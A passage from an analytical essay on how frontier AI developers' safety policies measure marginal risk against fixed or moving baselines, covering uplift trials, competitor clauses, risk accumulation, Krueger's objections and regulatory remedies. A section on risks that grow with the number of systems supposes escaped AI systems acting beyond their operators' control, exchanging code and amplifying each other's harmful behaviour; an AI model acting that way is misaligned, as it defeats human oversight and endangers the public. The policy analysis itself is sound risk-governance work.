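| Developers can't publish sensitive details | Have an advisory board review them, and give fuller reports to people with clearance |

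Standard control conditions would probably help most with the baseline problem. If every trial included a control group with the same defined set of tools, readers could compare results across trials. Researchers could then add a second control group with the best current open-weight model. The standard would need regular revision, though, because free tools keep improving. Paskov and colleagues quote a warning that gradual changes in the reference point can hide a large rise in what people can do.

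Some remedies conflict with each other or with the purpose of a trial. Using a single model version throughout makes the result easier to interpret, but the model is older by the time the result is published. Paying participants for success makes them behave more like motivated attackers, but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. One researcher proposed studying product releases in which some customers get access before others. This could provide thousands of participants cheaply, but only for work that ordinary customers do, so it is unlikely to help with studies of weapons uplift.

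Even with these remedies, a trial would need about 2,030 people per group to detect the 3-point uplift over an open-weight model. At the laboratory trial's full length of 156 hours per person, two such groups would spend more than 630,000 hours. If the trial scored partial progress instead, and the new model raised the average score by a quarter of the standard deviation (the typical spread between people), about 250 people per group would be enough. But partial progress may not lead to success. In the laboratory trial, people with AI models generally got further through the steps, but slightly fewer of them completed the core sequence.

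## The baselines that safety policies use

In the last section's invented trial, a new model raised people's success rate by 9 percentage points compared with web search, but by only 3 once the control group also had an open-weight model. Whether the developer has to strengthen its safeguards may depend on which comparison its safety policy uses. A safety policy is a document explaining how an AI developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these policies typically cover a few severe and irreversible risks and set thresholds at which the developer may pause until it has sufficient safeguards.

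In most mature safety-critical industries, companies estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and compare it with fixed criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk instead and have no shared baseline for it.

### Marginal risk and open-weight models

The concept of marginal risk became more prominent in AI policy during the debate over open-weight models. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) wrote that the critical question is how much risk these models add beyond the risk from closed models or older technology. They found little evidence either way. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) then proposed six steps for assessing a given kind of misuse in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

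1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open models add to the existing risk despite those defences.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

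The baseline consists of the existing risk and the existing defences. If email filters catch fraudulent messages equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, a model that writes such messages fluently may add little risk, which a test of writing skill alone would not show.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps, one study for each of seven kinds of misuse. Only Thiel and colleagues (2023), who studied child sexual abuse material, completed every step. Of the other six studies, four gave no evidence of marginal risk and two gave some.

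Musser (2023) showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but he did not examine whether the propaganda works or what it costs to run the accounts that spread it, which is probably the larger expense. Gopal and colleagues (2023) studied whether a language model could help untrained people obtain a pandemic virus, but did not compare that help with what the internet already offers. Thiel and colleagues did establish a baseline. On the forums they examined, less than 1% of the abuse material was photorealistic and computer-generated, and most of the computer-generated material came from one family of open image models.

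Seven studies can't show how common these gaps are across the field. A missing comparison is not evidence of low risk. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may still be sound, but that these studies don't, on their own, demonstrate an increase in risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had automatic testing tools and free attack software, and defenders could use the same models. When the researchers showed a piece of faulty code to the closed ChatGPT and the open Llama 2, both found the flaw.

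"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" finds that the marginal risk is considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop and face-swapping programs had existed for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 such images. But open image models let people build a version for a specific victim, which others could then use without any skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can withdraw them.

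The low estimate for software flaws dates from 2024. In CAISI's 2026 tests, an open-weight model refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning known flaws into attacks. Building an attack is a different task from finding a flaw, but the result is reason enough not to apply the estimate to current models.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Kapoor and colleagues let the analyst choose the reference point. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. If R(new) is the risk after a model's release, then

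pre-AI marginal risk = R(new) − R(world without modern AI)

post-AI marginal risk = R(new) − R(world with the models already available)

Suppose the risk was 2 units before modern AI, is 10 today and will be 11 after a new model's release. The new model's marginal risk is 9 against the pre-AI baseline and 1 against the post-AI baseline. Earlier models account for the difference of 8.

A post-AI baseline is close to replacement level, because an attacker who can't get the new model would use an existing one. But the baseline changes with every release, and Chen and Alaga warn that each model can then look safe while the total risk grows.

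A review of developers' safety policies found that they don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use, and it recommends that developers state this. The baseline's date also matters. ChatGPT and Llama 2 were both available in 2023, so a baseline set at the end of that year already includes some fairly capable AI. The main difference between it and a post-AI baseline is that it stays fixed.

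### Six companies' comparisons

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined these policies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation. Thirteen organisations had published such a policy by October 2025, and at least six of them referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives the wording analysed in the paper, except in Anthropic's row, which reflects its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

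| Company and version | Comparison | Role of competitors' weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023 (for new chemical and biological weapons), and past rates of AI progress (for automated research) | Can support a decision to go ahead, with extra disclosure and approval |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's model with similarly dangerous capabilities | Can lower OpenAI's required safeguards, under conditions |
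| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other publicly available models | Can lower the recommended level of security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Implied, if another model could enable the same attack |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models | Implied, if the other model is open-weight |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search | Implied at most, if "existing tools" include AI models |

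Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists an updated Meta framework from July 2025.

Amazon's thresholds for weapons and for cyberattacks both concern "material uplift" beyond existing tools, with internet search as the example. In the invented trial, the uplift is 9 points if "existing tools" means search and 3 points if it also includes free AI models. Amazon could reasonably call 9 points material and 3 points immaterial, so two careful readers who interpret "existing tools" differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

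Microsoft removes this ambiguity by explicitly including open-weight models. Its comparison is the closest of the six to a replacement-level baseline, but the passage does not specify whose alternatives count or at what cost.

Meta uses the most demanding test. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and either would let a terrorist group carry out an attack. Neither model would reach the threshold, because the group could use the other one. Similarly, removing Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not change the frontier cost-of-pass, because another model could always take its place. That result is sensible for a buyer, but it is an odd reason to classify a dangerous model as less than critical.

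Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. They point to a similar problem in law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five companies' mines, and exposure at any two would have caused his illness. Each company can argue that he would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine, but courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

### When a competitor's safeguards are weaker

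OpenAI added its clause on competitors in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability (the two danger levels in OpenAI's policy) but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must then

- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
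- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues that another developer's unprotected model limits how much its own safeguards can reduce risk. That seems right for an attacker who knows about both models and can easily switch. But being more protective than a careless competitor is a low standard. If the competitor blocks half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet that standard by blocking 51%. The policy's strictness therefore depends mostly on the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

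The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety policy made adoption of its protocols partly dependent on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed this broader clause in September, but the policy still allows a lower level of security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

Here, "security" means protection against theft of the model's parameters. The argument is strongest when the other model is open-weight, because anyone can download that model instead of stealing one. It is weaker when the other model is public but closed, because a thief would still have to break into one of the companies, and a second poorly protected company gives him another chance.

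A company that relies on such a clause has to measure someone else's product as its baseline. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company assessing a competitor's closed model may have only published test results to rely on, and these may exaggerate the model's abilities or come from tests that aren't comparable. Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside, because developers keep some of them confidential.

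A company that overestimates a competitor's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards will understate its own marginal risk. Commercial pressure gives a company a reason to make both mistakes. Williams and colleagues found that the policies don't explain how companies would make these comparisons. A clause limited to open-weight models would at least let outsiders check the baseline, since anyone can run those models.

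### Anthropic's reversal

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government authorities. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

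Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) restructured the policy to separate the safeguards Anthropic plans to maintain whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards.

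Competitors now matter mainly for Anthropic's stronger commitments. "Highly capable" in the table means that a model has passed the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
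| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments applies in a close race against competitors with weak safeguards, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how it affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get regulation. If its small share is a major part of the justification,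 the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve.

The rewrite also makes the policy weaker when Anthropic lacks information about its competitors, which it expects to be common. The old rule kept Anthropic's strict requirements in place unless another developer gave it a reason to lower them. Under the new rule, the commitment to match careful competitors doesn't apply until Anthropic has strong evidence that they are careful.

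Anthropic's policy is more informative in other respects. For every threat the policy covers, Anthropic must report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, so readers get more than a difference from an unstated baseline. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is limited.

### Baselines fixed in the past

Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons uses a fixed baseline. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. If a free model could already replace such a specialist in 2027, a new model that could do the same would still cross the threshold, even though it might offer no gain over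 the alternatives available that year.

The neighbouring threshold, for known types of weapon, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Anthropic does not attach a date to that phrase, so its policy contains both a fixed baseline and an unspecified one.

For research, the baseline is a speed. AI that accelerates AI research could produce all the other dangers sooner, so Anthropic has a threshold for it, which a model can cross in two ways. One is to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which Anthropic defines roughly as

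p ≥ 2 × the larger of e and f

Here p is the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities that Anthropic observes or expects. The baselines are e, the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and f, the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automation rather than extra staff or computing power, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

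Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate requires an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

Anthropic has had to clarify this definition repeatedly. The February version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that some readers could have read this as doubling researchers' productivity. That would be a much lower threshold, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

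In July, Anthropic addressed a harder case, in which progress without AI would have slowed. Suppose the fastest past rate on some capability index was 10 points a year, and the current rate would be 6 without AI but is 12 with it. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold is not crossed, since that requires 20 points a year, twice the fastest past rate. Anthropic excludes this case because such a trend may well continue at a steady pace rather than accelerate.

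This makes sense for the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of runaway progress, but it would be a poor way to measure how much AI contributes to research. The right baseline for that is the 6 points researchers would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe once every major laboratory uses it. A company could in principle run a control group of researchers without AI tools, but that would show only the effect on individual projects, not on the whole field's progress.

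Anthropic's published decisions from early 2026 show how much judgement such thresholds need. In February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it had written in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that this ability was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore committed to publish a separate sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

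The newer threshold's acceleration test measures the pace of AI progress instead of what a particular model can do. That creates its own measurement problems, and Anthropic admitted in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The policy's commitments to match careful competitors, or to delay when Anthropic is ahead, begin only when a model crosses this threshold.

### The European code of practice

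The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, starts from absolute risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company policies, companies that sign the code must set clear and measurable thresholds for how much of each systemic risk is acceptable. But the code also allows comparisons with other models.

According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let companies judge their security risk relative to open models. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety, meaning safeguards on how a model behaves and how people use it. The distinction is reasonable because an open-weight model of equal ability removes most of the reason to steal a closed one, but doesn't make the closed one harmless to its own users. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice will hurt more people if more people use it, whatever other chatbots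 do.

The code also lets a company compare its new model with a reference model to argue that the two are similarly safe. This resembles a European transport rule that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues contrast that rule with the way some AI companies use their competitors as a baseline. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a rival has had more fatal accidents.

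Comparing a new model with a reference model can show that the new model is safe enough only if the reference model's own risk is acceptable. Suppose a company can tolerate a 1% chance of some serious harm. If the reference model carries a 0.5% chance, showing that the new model is no riskier is enough to establish that the new model's risk, considered alone, is acceptable. If the reference model carries a 5% chance, the new model could pass the same comparison and still exceed the company's limit.

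## What fixed and moving baselines show about total risk

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with 2023 technology, and each of ten later model releases multiplies that chance by 1.25. Every developer holds back any model that would add two percentage points or more to the chance attackers already have.

| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Points added since the previous release | Points added since 2023 |
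|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 4.8% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 6.0% | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 7.5% | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 9.3% | 1.9 | 8.3 |

The attacker's chance of success rises ninefold to 9.3% over ten releases, but no single release adds more than 1.9 points. A moving baseline, which includes every model already available, measures only these individual increases, so no developer reaches the two-point limit. If the baseline is instead fixed at 2023, it captures the total rise, and the fifth release already exceeds the limit.

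Each step is also much harder to detect than the total rise. By the sample-size formula for uplift trials, researchers would need about 28,000 people per group to reliably detect the first step and about 3,500 for the last and largest, but only about 110 for the whole rise from 1% to 9.3%. Ten trials of ordinary size could therefore each show no significant difference while the attacker's chance of success rose ninefold.

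A relative limit would block these releases, because each one raises the chance by 25%. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. A 20% relative limit would block both the first release, which adds a quarter of a percentage point, and the tenth, which adds 1.9 percentage points.

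The chance of success is only part of the risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the annual damage from cyberattacks using four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage per success. If the ten releases also doubled the number of attackers, and nothing else changed, the expected damage would rise almost nineteenfold.

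### The case for a moving baseline

The developer of the tenth model can't undo the first nine releases. If it cancels its own release, attackers still have a 7.5% chance of success, so its decision controls 1.9 points of risk rather than 8.3. Only the moving baseline isolates the 1.9 points. If the tenth model were no better than one that attackers can already download, strong safeguards on it would cost money and might not protect anyone.

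*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses this reasoning to decide how much scrutiny an open-weight release needs. A model that only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, so the framework calls for simplified evaluation of releases well below the closed frontier. It reserves the most intensive testing and outside audits for releases beyond that frontier. These should be few, since open-weight models usually trail by several months. The framework also notes that a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm will follow, because users can train an open-weight model further and weaken its protections, which they can't do in the same way with a closed alternative.

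Fixed baselines can also mismeasure the risk AI adds because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose better computer defences halve every attacker's chance of success, whatever tools he uses. An attacker with the tenth model now succeeds 4.7% of the time, which is 3.7 points above the 1% of 2023. But with only the AI of 2023, he would succeed 0.5% of the time today, so newer AI is adding 4.2 points. The right fixed baseline is therefore today's world with only the AI of 2023, which evaluators have to estimate because nobody can observe it.

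The Forum also argues that a developer may be unable to keep to a fixed standard alone if its rivals have weaker safeguards. That is a good reason to doubt that one company will keep obeying a fixed limit, but it doesn't justify abandoning the limit as a baseline for measurement.

### Would attackers use the other model?

The claim that safeguards achieve little when an equally capable model without them is available depends on assumptions about attackers. Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to match those of an equally capable competing model without adding to misuse. Attackers must know about the competing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

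They question the condition on awareness, because an attacker may use the best-known model. Suppose a little-known model without safeguards gives attackers a 9% chance of success, and a well-known one with safeguards gives them 1%. If 60% of attackers know about the little-known model and use it, and the rest use the well-known one, the average chance is 5.8%. If the company behind the well-known model then removes its safeguards, the average rises by 3.2 percentage points to 9%, even though an equally dangerous model was already available.

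Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that switching models is easy, though they think it probably is in most cases. The main exception is switching from a closed model to an open-weight one, which can require computing hardware and some technical skill. An attacker who has built tools around one company's service may find it easier to wait for that company to relax its rules.

The last condition is the least likely to hold. In an attack with two stages, model A might succeed at the first stage 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, while model B does the reverse. Each model would complete the whole attack 9% of the time, so they would score the same on a test of complete attacks. But someone who used A for the first stage and B for the second would succeed 81% of the time.

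Evaluators can test for this by giving people both the new model and the existing one. Reflection AI's trial could not have detected this effect because each participant had either Beam or Kimi K3, but not both.

Among attackers, skilled groups come closest to meeting the first two conditions, because they follow new releases and can run open-weight models themselves. But they are also the most able to combine several models, so they are the least likely to meet the third. It seems unsafe to assume that a second unprotected model adds nothing unless someone has tested the two together.

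### Risks that grow with the number of systems

Accidents can harm people who never went looking for a dangerous model. Suppose a chatbot with good safeguards gives seriously harmful health advice in one of every million conversations, and a chatbot with weak safeguards does so in one of every 100,000. Two companies each handle 100 million conversations a month. If one has good safeguards and the other has weak ones, there are 1,100 harmful cases a month. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to match its competitor's, there are 2,000. The 900 additional cases are all among the careful company's own users, who are not protected by another chatbot already being unsafe.

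Williams and colleagues expect the same pattern for chatbots that worsen users' mental health or assist suicide attempts, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. The number of systems matters for loss of control too, meaning that an AI system acts in ways its operators can't stop. If each system has a chance q of causing such an event and the systems fail independently, the chance of at least one event among n systems is

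1 − (1 − q)^n

If each system has a 1% chance of failing (q = 1%) and failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1% for one system, 2% for two and 9.6% for ten. The chance is lower if the systems share a flaw, because they tend to fail together. It could be higher if they interact. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped systems might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

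In these cases, even a moving baseline should show a real increase in risk, as long as the evaluator counts the new system's own failures. It would be a mistake to treat the new system as a replacement for the old one. A terrorist who needs only one model may ignore the second, but both companies' customers are exposed to accidents.

All loss-of-control risk counts as added when the baseline is a world before modern AI, because nobody could lose control of advanced AI systems before they existed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method behind Murray and colleagues' estimates, starts from how often a harm occurred before language models and notes that loss of control has no such baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise prefers marginal limits for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for dangers that AI creates.

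### Accumulation and the race to the bottom

In the ten-release example, total risk rises because each developer applies its limit only to the risk added by its own release. This happens even though every developer is honest, keeps its safeguards and measures correctly. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up.

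They also describe a faster process, a race to the bottom, in which companies react to each other and the least careful one in effect sets the industry's standard. Suppose five companies each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a sixth releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. The other five could all cut their safeguards to 60% and still be more protective than the sixth. Each would then let through 40 dangerous requests in every 100 instead of one.

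Under a policy such as OpenAI's, a company could do this only if it also misjudged the effect on overall risk. Accumulation seems more likely because it doesn't require that misjudgement.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* identifies two ambiguities that make both problems worse. One is whether a company may include its own earlier models in the baseline. If so, a single company could make all ten releases in the example without reaching its limit. The other is whether a company may count models that it expects competitors to release. If so, two companies could each justify a reckless release by pointing to the other's plans. Counting only models that other companies have already released would prevent both outcomes, but risk could still accumulate across companies.

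### Krueger's objections and a reply

The AI researcher David Scott Krueger attacks the whole concept of marginal risk in *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that its conduct would not be acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless.

The arithmetic supports him. One such laboratory has an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two independent ones have a 21% chance between them, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. But this is the risk of an accident, which grows with the number of laboratories, so the analogy doesn't answer the argument about an attacker who already has an equally good model.

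Biologists sometimes reason about marginal risk. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the risk from one more relatively low. But those laboratories operate under strict regulation, unlike most AI developers.

Krueger's moral objection is that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a good excuse, but rarely for conduct that endangers everybody's life. He also thinks the concept discourages cooperation. Developers should agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks, he argues, but a policy that accepts competitors' behaviour as given makes the lack of an agreement seem normal.

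One of his practical objections is that a developer can stay below any limit on marginal risk by releasing smaller improvements more often. In the ten-release example, an eleventh release of the same kind would add 2.3 points and break the limit. If the developer split it into two equal improvements, the two releases would add 1.1 and 1.2 points, and both would pass. Risk also grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each raise it by 1% in a month, together they raise it by about 10%.

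Krueger's remaining argument is weaker. He writes that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. If the total is unacceptable, dividing it by such a small number won't make it much more acceptable.

A commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose that each developer independently has an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. Whoever gets there first determines the outcome, and has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe enough to prevent catastrophe. With n developers, the chance of catastrophe is

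(1 − 0.2^n) × 0.9

| Developers | At least one builds the system | Catastrophe | Points added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 72.0% | 72.0 |
| 2 | 96.0% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 |

The first developer accounts for nearly all of the risk. Going from two developers to three adds 2.9 points, far less than a third of 89.3.

Krueger accepted that his estimate was too simple, but correctly replied that it works better when risks are small. If each of three developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the third developer would add 0.98 points, almost exactly a third of that total. He added that the estimate can also fail when developers use similar technology, because their risks are then correlated.

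The reply corrects Krueger's arithmetic but strengthens his main complaint. Each of the three developers can truthfully claim that stopping alone would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 2.9 percentage points. These individual reductions add up to 8.6 points, but the chance would fall by 89.3 points if all three stopped. The individual figures therefore leave out about 81 points of the risk.

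The commenter agreed that such calculations leave out the possibility of coordination. Krueger suggested that at such high risk, even a lone developer would probably not want to go ahead. The developers' problem is then mainly trust, since each might be willing to stop if it were sure the others would.

Another comment objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI by marginal risk, and that developers take part because they believe their involvement improves the odds of a good future. Krueger replied that he was criticizing the use of marginal risk as an official concept, whatever individuals' motives were. Several companies have indeed written the concept into their safety policies.

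### Trains, power stations and asbestos

The European transport rule works very differently from a limit on marginal risk, although it looks like a moving baseline. *Mixing mainline and urban systems* (2018) explains that in France a new guided transport system must offer a level of risk "globally at least as good" as that of any equivalent existing system. The principle's French name is abbreviated as GAME or GAMAB. The *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME* (2022), from STRMTG, the French state body for the safety of guided transport, traces the legal requirement for urban systems to a decree of March 2017. STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (November 2025) applies the same principle to automated passenger transport on roads.

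The word "globally" allows trade-offs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a similar principle, under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. For example, a new tram could be slightly more dangerous at crossings if it were much less likely to derail.

Under this rule the baseline can only move towards safety. If the ten models in the example had to be at least as safe as what existed before, the first release would fail, because it raises the attacker's chance from 1% to 1.25%. Read literally, "any equivalent existing system" also requires a new tram line to match the safest comparable line, so a badly run competitor can't lower the standard.

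The rule would be hard to apply to AI. A tram line's safety can be measured in accidents per journey, and there are decades of records, whereas AI risk is harder to measure. Changes that make a model more useful to everyone will often make it more useful to attackers too, so a strict version of the rule could block almost every improvement. The rule also limits the risk of each system rather than the total risk. Two equally safe tram lines with equal traffic will have about twice as many accidents as one.

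Absolute limits can also fail to cap total risk when they apply to each plant or system separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that UK nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. A hundred plants at that limit would have a combined risk of about 1% a year. To limit total risk, a regulator therefore needs to know how many plants there are, just as an AI regulator would need to know how many systems are in use.

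Liability law deals more directly with the problem that the LessWrong commenter's numbers show. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, which is a question about the defendant's marginal contribution. Some legal systems drop this test when several parties contribute to a harm, so their courts can hold all five mining companies liable in the asbestos case from the last section.

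Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, for example if several image models contributed to fake sexual images of one person. A company that had recognized a danger and later weakened its safeguards because of a competitor would be especially vulnerable to such claims, since it could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. They don't offer this as a full legal analysis. Lawsuits also come after the harm, so they help with a catastrophe mainly if the threat of being sued changes what companies do beforehand.

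### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to report both baselines. The developer of the tenth model would report that it raises attackers' chance of success 1.9 points above what they can already achieve, and that this chance is now 8.3 points higher than with the AI of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also recommends that developers be more open about what causes the risk and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

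Reporting gains over both a fixed and a moving baseline requires one extra control group, since both comparisons can use the same results for the new model. Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview already had this design, with one group using only the internet and another using an earlier model. But publishing a worrying total gain doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

Readers could get the 8.3-point total from the moving baseline alone by adding up the ten steps, but only if every developer published its step on the same scale. If each step had an independent standard error of 1 point, the sum would have a standard error of 3.2 points. A direct comparison between the tenth model and a preserved baseline could have a standard error of only 1 point, which is a strong reason to freeze a dated reference.

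Evaluators could preserve a fixed baseline by archiving a set of open-weight models and ordinary software together with the tasks and marking rules. A human baseline is harder to preserve, because a programmer who has relied on AI for years might do worse without it than a similar programmer did in 2023. Tests that use only software would therefore be easier to repeat years later than uplift trials, which need human participants.

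The frozen reference could serve as a limit if the cumulative increase above it were capped. Krueger mentions the possibility of allowing a certain rate of increase, but had not seen anyone propose it. In the example, a cap of four points above the 2023 level would allow seven releases and stop the eighth. The eighth model's developer could fairly complain that this model would add only 1.2 points, while the previous seven had together added 3.8.

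Any such cap needs a rule for dividing the allowance among developers. Allocating it first come, first served would reward companies for rushing. Equal shares would require someone to decide in advance how many developers there will be, and open-weight models that had already used part of the allowance would stay in circulation.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that limits the risk from each component of an AI system. This is only a partial precedent for an industry-wide cap, because a company can control all the components of its own system but not other companies' releases. Such a cap would probably need a government to enforce it.

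The Frontier Model Forum suggests a milder commitment, under which developers would keep safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This could slow a race to the bottom, but the baseline would still move, because the commitment would weaken if the industry's standards fell.

Williams and colleagues find it especially plausible that risk would accumulate unnoticed if no regulator or other body monitored the total. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes such a body, modeled on bank regulation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators examined individual banks but were poorly equipped to manage risks building up across the whole sector. Under Mehta's proposal, AI developers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government coordinator, which would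 also track an index of how fast the sector's exposure was growing. Requirements would tighten when that growth surged and relax when it slowed.

The exposure of a model m is

exposure(m) = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model, A is how autonomously it can act, and R is how many users and other systems it can affect. A and R are scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the sector. This moving scale is a weakness for tracking total risk, although Mehta regards it as an advantage. If every system became twice as autonomous, every value of A would stay the same. Measuring A against the most autonomous system of a stated year would solve this.

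An index of growth also can't replace a measure of the total, since growth can slow while the total is dangerously high. The proposal covers systems that developers use internally first and leaves public releases for later. It would be voluntary at first, because neither of the US agencies Mehta suggests as coordinators has the authority to demand reports.

A body of this kind would also need estimates of total risk, which are still crude. Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks and compared each with a baseline of little or no AI use. In seven of the nine, the AI of 2025 increased the expected damage. Nine human experts provided estimates for one scenario, and language models playing the role of experts did so on a larger scale. The language models' estimates of total risk were lower than the humans', and the gap grew as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise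 against using their exact numbers for decisions, so a regulator couldn't yet base a cap of four points on them.
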